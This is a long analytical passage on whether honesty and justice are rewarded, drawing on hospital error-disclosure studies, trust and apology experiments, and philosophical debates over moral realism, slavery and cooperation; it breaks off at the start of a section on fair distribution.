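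Honesty could speed up the first repair because nobody can fix a fault they don't know about. If nurses report each mix-up with probability *r*, the manager will first hear of one after an average of 1/*r* mix-ups, including the one reported. That is 1.25 mix-ups on a ward where nurses report 80% of them and 4 on a ward where they report 25%. Separating the drugs after the first report will therefore spare, on average, nearly three more patients on the first ward than on the second, but reporting won't spare anyone if the manager doesn't act on it.

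In the second repair, honesty could prevent a lawsuit. A patient who can't otherwise find out what went wrong may have to sue, and then both sides pay lawyers for months or years to establish what the hospital already knew.

### Counting errors by counting reports

Researchers who want to know whether honest teams make fewer mistakes often have only the teams' own reports to go on.

| | Team A | Team B |
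|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 10 | 20 |
| Errors reported | 8 | 5 |
| Share reported | 80% | 25% |

Team A makes half as many errors as Team B but looks worse. If the hospital reprimands Team A for its eight reports, the team may well report only four next year. Its record would then look better than Team B's, but it would be making as many errors as before, and the hospital would have half as many chances to correct them.

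Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, came across this problem while studying drug errors in the 1990s. She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. But according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises her 1996 paper, detected error rates across eight units were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She concluded that detected error rates depend on people's willingness to report errors as well as on how many they make.

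Eight units is a very small sample, and other explanations are possible. A popular manager might be lax, or the units with the best reputations might have had the sickest patients, who need more drugs. But the way the units worked supports Edmondson's reading. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

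One solution is to have independent reviewers look for the errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which such reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. When staff report such a small share of errors, a small change in candour can hide a large change in safety. If a hospital halved its errors while its staff went from reporting one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the number of reports would stay the same.

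Staff can also correct a mistake without anyone learning from it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Edmondson, 2003) describes a patient whom staff had prepared for a colonoscopy, at some expense and discomfort, before the specialist reviewed her case. The specialist saw that she didn't need the procedure and cancelled it. That helped this patient, but the same thing could happen to the next one unless somebody asked why the preparation had come before the review.

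Aviation has a well-known system for spreading such information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons with the whole industry. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A single report can alert other pilots to a hazard like the mountain near Dulles, but the number of reports can't show how safe flying is, for the same reason that it can't rank the two hospital teams.

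### Telling patients what went wrong

Until 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually handed a patient's claim for compensation to a defence lawyer. That July it began to investigate each claim itself. It admitted fault and offered compensation if it found an error, and otherwise explained its conclusion and fought the claim if necessary. By February 2003 it was also looking into injuries that staff or patients had reported, and telling patients what it found.

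*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007 to compare the years before and after the programme.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
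| Average liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Many doctors had feared that admitting mistakes would invite lawsuits, and these figures are evidence against that. It is less clear that the programme caused the improvement, because the study had no control group. A 1994 Michigan law had limited some damages and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and claims fell across the state in the later years of the study. In the programme's favour, the health system's claim rate was flat before July 2001 and fell afterwards. Its actuaries had expected the rate to stay about the same until 2008, and it ended up more than 25% lower. But a forecast based on the health system's earlier experience could easily have missed a statewide decline.

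Most of the savings came from paying patients less, which accounted for $9.74 of the $11.13 saved per $1,000 of revenue. Only $1.38 came from lower legal costs. The health system paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and about 32 afterwards. If it was injuring fewer people, everyone benefited. But if injured patients accepted an apology when they could have won money, the health system gained at their expense. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and couldn't tell from their data why fewer patients were paid.

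Incident reports don't settle the question. Staff filed 2,660 in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008, but that rise isn't evidence that care had become six times as dangerous, just as Team A's eight reports aren't evidence that the team was careless. Nor was the programme the only reason for this candour, since reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000.

The Michigan system also made it unusually easy for doctors to be honest. It employed them, insured them through its own company and generally settled claims in its own name, so its doctors seldom appeared in the national register of malpractice payments. A surgeon who buys her own insurance and has her own record to protect has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

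### Hospitals with something to compare them to

A comparison group can greatly change the estimated effect of a disclosure programme. If claims fall from 10 to 6 a year at a hospital that discloses its errors, the programme seems to have prevented four a year. But if claims also fall from 10 to 7 at similar hospitals without a programme, a better estimate is one.

Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) made this kind of comparison for four Massachusetts hospitals in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*. "Communication-and-resolution" is the general name for programmes like Michigan's. Some of the hospitals had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs than their peers, but the programme made no significant difference to other outcomes. None of the four did worse. This result is more modest than Michigan's, but probably more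 reliable. It suggests that a hospital can tell patients the truth without losing money, but not that doing so will save it a large amount.

An earlier study, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), helps to explain why the cost was so low. It found that 91% of the events the hospitals' programmes handled didn't qualify for compensation. Only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit, and the median payment was $75,000. So the hospitals were mostly being honest about harm they didn't have to pay for. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* found that hospitals there dealt well with injuries that weren't due to substandard care, but were less consistent about offering money when their care had been at fault.

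*What's New in the Patient Safety World*, from Patient Safety Solutions, reports that a Tennessee health system resolved 43% of injuries from medical error with an apology alone. Some of those patients may have wanted nothing more, but others may not have known what they could have claimed.

Newer results are consistent with those from Massachusetts. The KevinMD opinion article *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (2026) describes a 2026 review which found that resolution times, lawsuits, costs and settlements either fell or stayed the same under these programmes. The review found little evidence about effects on patients, families or the quality of care. The article also mentions a 2025 study from Tennessee in which claims fell by 42% and defence costs by 58%.

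That last gap matters because preventing the next injury was half the reason for being honest. In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue that an investigation is more likely to uncover dangerous practices when it doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. This is plausible, but Boothman co-wrote the Michigan study and has long promoted such programmes. Experts quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Study* said researchers still had to establish a link between the programmes and safety.

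Evidence from Pennsylvania, where a 2002 law tried to increase disclosure, is less favourable to hospitals. *Breaking the Silence*, a paper on nurses in Saudi Arabia, cites research which found that disclosed claims settled for much more than undisclosed ones, while the number of claims per 1,000 admissions didn't change. Settlements may have been higher only because hospitals disclosed the worst injuries, which are hard to hide and expensive to compensate. But even if disclosure itself raised the payments, that wouldn't show it was a mistake, because the hospitals may have owed patients the money.

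### Cheating with and without a lie

Disclosure programmes combine honesty with explanations, apologies and money, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated some of them in a laboratory experiment with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to return. These choices were scripted, with nothing returned in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that.

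Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false message in which the partner offered to return $12. The rest received no message. Before the third round, participants received an apology, a promise that the partner would return $9 from then on, both, or neither.

Participants whose partner had cheated them without lying came to trust him again once he began to return money. Those whose partner had also lied recovered much less trust. When the partner sent no promise or apology, their fitted probability of passing the money in round six was 36 percentage points lower than that of participants who had been cheated but not lied to. In round three, a promise raised trust by 58 points among participants who hadn't been lied to, but by only about 7 points among those who had. By round six, participants trusted a partner who had kept returning money about as much whether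 or not he had promised to. The apology made no significant difference to either group, but it was short and written, and offered no explanation or repayment.

Schweitzer and colleagues also calculated what the partner would have earned per round, averaged over the different messages:

| | Partner who lied | Partner who sent no false message |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–2 | $12.10 | $8.53 |
| Rounds 3–6 | $3.95 | $6.48 |

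The lies brought in an extra $7.14 over the first two rounds because more people passed their money. After that, the liar earned $2.53 less per round. On these averages, he was still ahead after round four but behind after round five. A swindler who can find a new victim every few days avoids the later losses that would cancel out his gain.

Real victims would often forgive less readily than these participants did. After each round, participants learned what their partner had decided, even if they had kept their money, so they could watch him reform at no risk. Someone who stops doing business with a cheat usually doesn't find out that he has changed. In the contrite moral systems that Peña and colleagues modelled, one cooperative act restores a person's good name, but many participants who had been lied to still kept their money after several cooperative acts.

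The comparison also includes no honest person, only a cheat who lied and a cheat who said nothing. Not every lie damages trust. *Prosocial Lies* (2014) reports that people can trust someone more after a lie meant to benefit them.

### When a denial works better than an apology

Participants in that experiment knew what their partner had done. When nobody can be sure what a partner did, an apology has the drawback of removing the doubt.

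Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. Her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income, either because she didn't know the tax rules or deliberately, depending on the version. She either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. The table gives the students' average rating, on a seven-point scale, of how likely they would be to hire her.

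| | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Accused of ignorance, truth unknown | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Accused of ignorance, found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Accused of cheating, truth unknown | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Accused of cheating, found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |

Apologising was the better choice for ignorance in both experiments, but for cheating it was better only if the truth came out. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge character. Everyone makes mistakes, so one mistake doesn't prove that an accountant is incompetent, and she can promise to learn. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so a single admission convinces them that she is dishonest.

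These ratings allow a rough estimate of when lying benefits a cheat. Denying gains her 0.88 points if the truth stays hidden and loses her 1.25 if it comes out, so she does better by denying when the chance of exposure is below 0.88/(0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%. The estimate combines two groups of students and treats every point on the scale as equal, so the exact figure means little. Being caught in the lie made her less likely to be hired, but it didn't make her seem less honest. Students who learned that she had cheated and then lied about it rated her integrity at 2.72, against 2.63 if she had cheated and apologised.

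A guilty person's denial works as long as innocent people also have good reason to deny accusations, because others can't easily tell guilty denials from innocent ones. Students who learned that a job candidate was innocent of cheating rated their likelihood of hiring her at 5.67 if she had denied the accusation and 4.38 if she had apologised. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found silence a poor response to accusations about either integrity or competence. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) also found an advantage for denial when the accused was a company.

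The students were judging a stranger in a film who had done them no harm, and a client who had lost money might look harder for the truth. Still, the results fit the earlier ones. Honesty benefits people more than concealment when the other person will probably find out anyway and both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, but not when exposure is unlikely or a liar would be gone before it happened.

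A nurse who reports her own mistake often risks a reprimand for something nobody else may ever notice, while the benefit goes to future patients. NASA's reporting system and the Michigan programme both made honesty less risky for the person who speaks up. Where an organisation doesn't do that, staff may have the strongest reasons to hide the faults it most needs to hear about.

### Does honesty keep an organisation alive?

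These studies measured errors, claims, costs and trust. Neither they nor the research on trust between firms followed organisations to see whether the honest ones lasted longer. Michigan's liability costs fell from about 1.9% of revenue to 0.8%. That saving could rescue a hospital with annual losses of 1% of revenue, but not one with losses of 10%.

A study of survival would also face a version of the reporting problem. In a hypothetical sample, 200 firms each discover a dangerous fault in a product. A hundred admit it, and 15 of these go bankrupt within ten years. The other hundred hide it. Journalists expose 20 of them, of which 10 go bankrupt, and 4 of the 80 that nobody catches also go bankrupt. The true failure rates are 15% for the honest firms and 14% for the dishonest ones. But a researcher who learns about dishonesty from newspapers will count the 80 undetected firms as honest. She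 will find that half of the exposed firms failed, compared with 19 of the 180 others, or about 11%, and will conclude that dishonesty makes a firm much more likely to fail.

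## Does injustice make a social order unstable?

When a society treats people badly, they may strike, riot, run away or stop caring about their work, and these reactions may reveal the society's faults. The American philosopher Railton (1986) built a theory of ethics partly on this idea in *Moral Realism*. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Railton argued that moral facts are ordinary facts about people and their circumstances, and that they help to explain what happens in history. If he is right, the fall of an unjust institution can be evidence about morality.

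### How an "ought" can explain a collapse

Railton introduces the argument with a roof that collapsed under heavy snow. The builder had used rafters measuring two inches by six, and someone might explain the collapse by saying that they ought to have been at least two by eight. This is a good explanation even though it contains an "ought", because everyone agrees that a roof should stay up, engineers know what size of rafter would hold that much snow, and snow brings down roofs that are too weak. An engineer could replace the "ought" with an "if" by saying that a roof of this design needs rafters of at least two by eight if it is to bear this much snow.

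He calls this a criterial explanation. It explains an event by pointing to a standard that something failed to meet, and it requires a process that tends to eliminate whatever fails. Snow tends to eliminate roofs with inadequate rafters, whatever the builder thinks about rafters. To explain social changes in the same way, he needs a standard for societies and a process that tends to eliminate those that fail to meet it.

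### What is good for people, and what is right

The standard starts from what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want himself to drink clear liquids instead. Railton says that Lonnie therefore has an "objective interest" in clear liquids, whatever he wants.

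People can learn what is in their interest without understanding why. Lonnie sees a familiar sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles and feels better the next day. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, though he may never find out why they help.

On this account, moral rightness is what it would be rational for people to approve if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. Arrangements can meet this standard to different degrees. In an invented example, 10 owners and 90 labourers live on an estate, and the numbers measure how well the arrangement serves each person's interests.

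| | Each owner | Each labourer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers may not leave | 50 | 1 | 590 |
| Labourers may leave | 20 | 6 | 740 |

Someone who counted all 100 people equally would let the labourers leave. The owners would rather keep them, and probably will as long as they run the estate.

### Unrest as feedback

Railton argues that when a social order heavily discounts a group's interests, the group's discontent creates a potential for unrest. Whether unrest breaks out depends on circumstances. Labourers, for example, may not rebel because they grew up believing that their position is natural, live too far apart to organise, or are terrified of the owners. A war that weakens the owners could change this, as could a new source of money or the news that labourers elsewhere have won.

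He argues that trouble can begin before anyone believes the arrangement is unjust. This is his reply to the objection that people rebel only because they think their treatment unjust, whether or not it is. Suppose everyone on the estate, including the labourers, considers the arrangement fair. The labourers are still hungry and exhausted. They may lose heart, work badly and ignore the overseer, and this discontent may later help explain why they come to think the arrangement unfair.

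Unrest then puts pressure on those who make the rules to give the group's interests more weight. Railton mentions revolts against feudal estates, and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. The protesters need not be trying to build a fairer society, since a group that has suffered for generations often acts only when someone takes away a customary right, and asks only to have it back. Protesters have also won concessions in very hierarchical societies, so the mechanism doesn't depend on democracy.

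He does not claim that there is a law of progress. Other forces work against progress, and the same pressure can lead a society to include one group while excluding another. At most, he expects an uneven trend, over a very long time, towards including groups that can organise, and in some conditions he expects the opposite. But where the mechanism operates, he thinks we can use history, with qualifications, as "something like experimental evidence" about which practices serve everyone's interests.

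Railton learns from the past differently from Campbell, who thought that old customs deserved some respect because they had lasted. Railton looks at where arrangements came under strain and whose interests they had ignored, and he doesn't endorse a norm just because history produced it. He also suggests a way to criticise present morality. If this kind of pressure played no significant part in producing a common moral intuition, we have grounds to question the intuition, however strongly we feel it.

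However, people can be discontented even when Railton's standard is met, though their discontent is supposed to reveal departures from it. The standard adds up everyone's interests, so it can allow a few people to be treated very badly. Suppose a town of 1,000 people makes 20 of them do dangerous work. Each of the 20 loses 30 units, and each of the other 980 gains one. The total rises by 980 − 600 = 380, so the arrangement meets the standard, but the 20 have strong reason to rebel. Someone who thinks justice gives priority to the worst off would take their rebellion as a sign of injustice, while someone who only adds up gains and losses would not. Railton concedes that his historical account is too coarse to decide between his standard and close rivals, including some that take distribution into account.

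### Where the pressure should work

The theory predicts that some moral norms will improve earlier and more reliably than others. Railton expects the mechanism to work best where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm others. It also helps if people can see the benefits of restraint even in a small group, and if each person's good behaviour encourages others to behave well. His clearest examples are the rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking. Even a poor and weak man can steal a neighbour's tools or break an agreement, so his stronger neighbours also gain from the rules.

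He expects the mechanism to do badly where basic interests conflict, where one side can do far more harm than the other, and where the gains from cooperation are hard to see. His examples include slavery, caste, authoritarian government, inequality between men and women, and how much people owe to strangers. Similarly, he expects rules against invasion between societies to be stronger than rules about sharing wealth between them.

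Much of the ethnographic evidence fits this view. Most of the societies that Curry and colleagues surveyed approved of returning favours and respecting property, but the Turkana norm against raiding protects only other Turkana. Railton notes that rules against theft and violence have often applied only within a group, though he sees a long, often interrupted trend towards extending them to all human beings.

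But he already knew most of this history when he made the predictions, so their success is weaker evidence than if he had predicted something unknown. A simpler theory predicts many of the same patterns without needing a standard of rightness. According to this theory, norms protect people to the extent that those people can make trouble for anyone who ignores the norms. Nearly everyone can make trouble over theft, but few slaves can make much trouble over slavery.

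### Slavery as a test

A moral explanation explains an event by a moral fact. *Moral Explanations* gives the example that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise, a claim Cohen (1997) defends in *The arc of the moral universe*.

Cohen argues that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the interests of the enslaved in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same conflict made slavery harder to maintain, because slaves resisted in ways that were costly to their owners and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds. The facts that made slavery wrong therefore also helped to end it. The philosopher Andrés Luco has since argued more generally that moral facts are natural facts and can cause moral progress, using abolition as one of his examples.

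Enslaved people resisted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says some ran away, some killed the families that held them, and others founded free communities in the backcountry of the Americas. In 1791, rebels in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, began the revolution that ended slavery there and created Haiti.

Slavery lasted more than three hundred years in both Brazil and Cuba. If its injustice had given a slave system even a 1% chance of ending each year, only about one system in twenty would have lasted that long (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Brazil and Cuba aren't independent cases, because both relied on the Atlantic slave trade. The chance of abolition also may have been close to zero for centuries and then risen sharply. But for most of that time, whatever pressure injustice exerted was too weak to end slavery. Railton raises plantation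 slavery as an objection to his own view, noting that it emerged late in history and lasted for hundreds of years, though he calls it one of the most brutal social arrangements ever.

Brown explains how slave owners suppressed resistance. A slave who disobeyed could lose an ear or an arm, and Brown thinks it extraordinary that there were any rebellions at all. Those who escaped were seldom safe, because others could identify them as former slaves by the colour of their skin.

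Railton's theory allows an unjust society to remain stable, since it holds that repression can prevent unrest. This makes the theory hard to test, because it can attribute a slave revolt to injustice and the absence of one to repression. To rule out either outcome, it would have to specify beforehand how much repression is enough to prevent a revolt. Railton accepted that the theory needs an informative account of when discontent turns into protest, and he thought social historians were beginning to provide one.

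### Was abolition likely?

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. Brown argues that the abolition of the trade, and then of slavery itself, was very unlikely. The trade was economically strong in the eighteenth century, and slavery was still valuable in the nineteenth. He knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that decided to stop, even when abolitionists campaigned against them. In his view, ideals weren't enough, and abolition also had to seem useful to very important people. He grants that nobody can prove what would have happened without the abolitionists.

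Moral doubts about slavery were much older than the movement that ended it. A long tradition of Latin legal writing held that slavery was contrary to natural law, though an accepted custom among nations. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas questioned the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. According to Brown, critics before the eighteenth century attacked particular practices but didn't demand an end to slavery everywhere. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues, according to a review in the New York Review of Books, that for a long time moral arguments against slavery, duelling and foot-binding didn't change what people did. He attributes the eventual change mainly to new ideas of honour.

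Injustice may still put an institution under pressure, but an institution weakened in this way can last for decades if little else strains it. This makes it harder to learn which institutions are unjust by seeing which ones end.

Suppose that, out of 100 unjust institutions and 100 just ones, 30 of the unjust and 25 of the just end within a century. Injustice has raised the risk of ending by a fifth, but we would learn very little about whether an institution was just from knowing only whether it survived. If it ended, the probability that it was unjust rises from 50% to about 55%, because 30 of the 55 institutions that ended were unjust. If it survived, the probability falls to about 48%.

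The effect of injustice on stability may be no larger than Blanton and colleagues found. The more authoritarian states they studied had more unrest than the better-governed ones, as Railton would expect, but their policies lasted nearly as long.

### How outsiders came to object

Most British abolitionists were neither slaves nor slaveholders, so slavery didn't sacrifice their own interests. Railton's mechanism allows for allies of a mistreated group, but he says little about why people become allies.

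Moral argument seems to have had some influence. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter arguing that slavery violated the slaves' right to liberty. It shook him, and he found he couldn't refute it without rejecting his own republican principles, though at first he went on defending slavery.

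In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he now gives more credit to the moral ideas of the eighteenth century than he did when he wrote his book on abolition. He thinks these new ideas deepened an existing bias against slavery. He also says campaigners focused on making people face what they already knew about the slave trade but preferred not to think about.

If Brisbane was troubled because slavery really was wrong, slavery's injustice had an effect through his beliefs. But a moral belief can change what people do whether or not it is true. Many slaveholders sincerely believed they had a right to their slaves, and acted on that belief too.

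It is also possible that people's moral perception didn't improve much. For most of history, people may have regarded slavery as a misfortune that no society could do without, as many now regard poverty. They could seriously consider abolition once they saw economies prosper with free workers. On this account, people stopped tolerating slavery mainly because they had learned that society didn't need it.

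The date slavery ended can also be misleading. The United States abolished it in 1865, but after federal troops withdrew from the South in 1877, white Southerners restored much of the old subordination through segregation, disenfranchisement and violence. A historian who recorded only the date of abolition would count the injustice as over, even though much of it soon returned.

### Does "unjust" explain anything?

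Someone can accept all of this history and still doubt that moral facts had any part in it. Enslaved people hated slavery, some could resist, and some powerful outsiders found reasons to act against it. That explanation relies on interests, beliefs and power, but not injustice. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, argues that the debate had concentrated on whether moral facts are relevant to explaining events, while the usual argument for realism requires that they belong in the best explanation. He writes that nobody had made the case that they do.

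The philosopher David Brink offered one reason to think that injustice sometimes explains protest. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument for Moral Realism*, sets it out using South Africa before 1990. Particular laws and economic restrictions provoked protest there, but slightly different ones would have done so too. On this argument, injustice is what all these possible sets of restrictions have in common, so saying that people protested because of the injustice gives information that a list of the actual laws would leave out.

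The same is true of temperature. When hot water cracks a glass, particular molecules do the damage, but other molecules at the same temperature would have cracked it too. Saying that the water was at 100°C conveys this, which a description of every molecule would not.

The sets of laws have more in common than injustice, however. Brink's own term was "racial oppression", which Sinclair replaced with "injustice" to suit his discussion. All the laws would also have kept most of the population poor and powerless, in ways that they resented and could organise against. The description "resented by people able to resist" therefore fits the same cases, and it better explains why a scattered and terrorised group may not revolt for generations, however unjust its treatment, and why fair arrangements sometimes fall. White Southerners bitterly resented the rights that freed slaves had gained after the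 Civil War, and they were strong enough to take most of those rights away.

Railton has a good reply, which is that resentment itself needs explaining. The labourers on the estate once thought their treatment fair, so "resented by people able to resist" describes the arrangement only on the eve of the revolt. To explain why they came to resent it, we have to mention that it had left them hungry and worn out for years while serving the owners well.

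This reply shows that neglected interests can explain something current feelings cannot. But the explanation still refers to hunger and exhaustion. It counts as a moral explanation only if wrongness consists in neglecting some people's interests in this way. Railton proposes that as a definition and doesn't claim to prove it. He grants that a person may fully understand the definition and still ask whether a practice that satisfies it is right, so the gap Hume noticed remains. He thinks we should judge such a definition by how clear it is, whether it preserves the normal use of moral words, and whether it leads to good theories.

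Sinclair accepts that moral explanations are sometimes good but denies that they support realism. A good explanation may contain the word "unjust", but this doesn't settle what the word means or whether it refers to a property. For example, some philosophers think that calling something unjust expresses an attitude towards it. They could agree with a realist that "the injustice caused the revolt" gives useful information about the revolt, but disagree about what kind of claim it is.

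### What data could tell these explanations apart

Railton offered his theory as a sketch and said he was not competent to judge how good it was. Historians could test part of it. They would need to measure how badly a social order treated a group, using evidence such as death rates, adult height or hours of work rather than the group's complaints. They would also need evidence from before any unrest began of what the group's members thought of their treatment and how well they could organise.

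Suppose two sets of villages were equally contented and equally well organised in 1700, but in one set landlords took so much grain that far more children died. If those villages rebelled more often over the next fifty years, the harm would explain a difference that earlier resentment and power could not. If both sets rebelled equally often, the simpler theory, which uses only resentment and power, would explain the rebellions just as well.

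A different comparison could test whether it matters that the harm is unjust. Researchers could compare groups that an arrangement mistreats with groups that lost an unfair privilege under it, such as slaveholders after abolition. The invented figures below show the number of arrangements, out of 100 of each kind, that the aggrieved group overturned within fifty years.

| | Group able to resist | Group unable to resist |
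|---|---|---|
| Arrangement mistreats the group | 40 | 5 |
| Arrangement removed the group's unfair privilege | 40 | 5 |

If real data looked like this, a group's power would matter a great deal, and whether its complaint was just would make no difference. If instead mistreated groups that could resist overturned 60 arrangements and formerly privileged groups overturned 20, injustice would look much more important.

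Even that result would have other explanations. A slave usually loses far more through slavery than a slaveholder loses through abolition, and so has a stronger motive to keep fighting. Mistreated groups are also often larger. Researchers would normally adjust for these differences by comparing groups of similar size with similar losses. But on Railton's standard, an arrangement is right or wrong because of how much everyone gains or loses, so adjusting for losses would remove most of what he means by injustice. Without that adjustment, researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to injustice or just to the size of their own losses.

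Someone would also have to decide which row each group belongs in. A slaveholder filling in the table in 1866 might well have put himself in the first row, as the victim of a government that had seized his property. To correct him, researchers would have to judge that he had no right to own people, and they could not learn that by counting revolts.

### People who cannot protest

The trend Railton cautiously expects favours groups that can mobilise to some degree. In a footnote, he admits that children and future generations present a special problem because they can't. Pressure on their behalf has to come from other people who have come to care about their interests as part of their own. He compares this concern to people's concern for their future selves, who can't make demands either. He says little about how concern for others develops.

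Concern alone may not protect a child. Even Chinese parents who hated foot-binding bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry. A girl of six could cry, but she was too young to organise a movement against the practice.

People can't protest an injustice before they are born. Suppose a town saves money by burying poisonous waste in cheap drums that will start to leak after 150 years. The savings pay for a school and lower taxes, and nobody living there has any reason to complain. A historian who studied the 150 years before the leak would find no strikes, riots or petitions about the drums. The people who later drink the poisoned well water will be able to protest, but only after everyone who chose the drums has died.

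## Are moral facts facts about cooperation?

Railton tied right and wrong to people's interests. In *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue instead that moral truths are truths about human cooperation and the practices that support it. Cooperation is closer than interests to what researchers on fisheries, communes and firms have measured. If Sterelny and Fraser are right, a good enough study of which rules let people work together would also be a study of ethics.

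Sterelny and Fraser start from the point that some norms help people cooperate better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them, and they cite Ostrom's findings about shared resources as one example. They define a moral truth as a maxim that belongs to one of the best available sets of norms. The best sets are those that would produce large gains from cooperation if people adopted them, with the gains "appropriately distributed, and hence stable". Sterelny and Fraser don't expect a single best set for all of humanity, because which sets are best depends on a group's size, diversity and way of life. Their view is still a form of moral realism, since a whole society could be wrong about whether its rules support cooperation.

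### How people could learn such facts

Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways people could come to hold true moral beliefs. A child who shares food notices a friend's pleasure and feels pleased in turn, which makes norms of sharing easier to learn. Adults in a mixed society can see whether neighbours with different norms help one another or waste their lives in feuds. In the past, cultural group selection favoured communities whose norms kept the peace.

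If the conditions for cooperation had been different, people would probably hold different moral beliefs. Sterelny and Fraser think that a rule against cruelty spread partly because it is true, and that it helped to end cruelty as public entertainment. They conjecture that we would feel differently about cruelty if cooperation required wide support for cruel punishments.

This is their answer to debunking arguments, which hold that a belief is unjustified if its causes would have produced it whether or not it was true. They accept such an argument against religion. Fear of a watchful god might make people behave well whether or not the god exists, and details such as whether a gatekeeper guards heaven or someone weighs the heart against a feather would make no difference. The content of a moral norm makes more difference. For example, if a rule for sharing a canal leaves the last farm dry,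 the farm's owner has a reason to break the rule.

Sterelny and Fraser defend ordinary morality only in part, comparing it to ancient astronomy. People in the ancient Mediterranean were wrong about what the planets were and how they moved, but they could still steer by the stars and keep a calendar. Witch-hunters had no comparable success, even by their own standards, because burning a neighbour didn't save the crops. Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs are more like the astronomy, mixed with error and superstition but good enough to guide people through some real problems.

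However, someone who doubts a local norm often faces pressure to conform, whereas a sailor who doubted the local theory of the stars seldom did. Norms coordinate people and mark who belongs to the group, and they can do both without being true. Where custom forbids men and women to talk to each other, a man who ignores it will seem strange and unpredictable, so he has a reason to follow the rule and even to believe in it, although it prevents a great deal of useful cooperation. Elites also shape norms to suit themselves. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral thinking may have reflected the facts about cooperation more accurately among egalitarian foragers than in the first states. If so, written history begins at about the time when norms became a less reliable guide to those facts.

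### An "ought", or advice?

Suppose Maria asks why she ought to keep a promise. Sterelny and Fraser can tell her that promise-keeping supports cooperation and that people avoid partners who break their word. That is good advice if she wants partners, just as "you ought to take the early train" is good advice for a traveller who wants to arrive by noon. Hume could accept both without giving up his view that facts alone don't imply an "ought", because each depends on what the person already wants.

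Sterelny and Fraser describe morality as a version of prudence, and grant that doing right sometimes goes against a person's interests. A swindler who leaves town every few days, for example, has much less use for advice about cooperating. They answer that evolution gave people moral commitments that don't depend on a calculation each time, so an honest woman keeps her promise even when she could profit by breaking it. This explains her conduct, but not why the swindler, who has no such commitment, ought to do the same. Sterelny and Fraser acknowledge that their account neither explains moral authority nor explains it away.

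Naturalists have a better reply to Moore. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H₂O. A person could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, and yet it was. So the fact that someone can sensibly ask "this rule supports cooperation, but is it right?" doesn't prove that rightness is something else. (Sterelny and Fraser accept this reply, although they don't think norms correspond to facts about cooperation as neatly as water does to its molecules.)

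The reply defeats Moore's argument that moral facts and facts about cooperation must be different, but it provides no evidence that they are the same. Chemists could discover what water is because they had undisputed samples of it. An equivalent discovery in ethics would need undisputed examples of right and wrong conduct.

### What counts as an appropriate share?

Sterelny and Fraser's definition depends heavily on the words "appropriately distributed". Suppose a village of 100 people can adopt either of two sets of norms, and anyone who left would gain only 2 by living alone.

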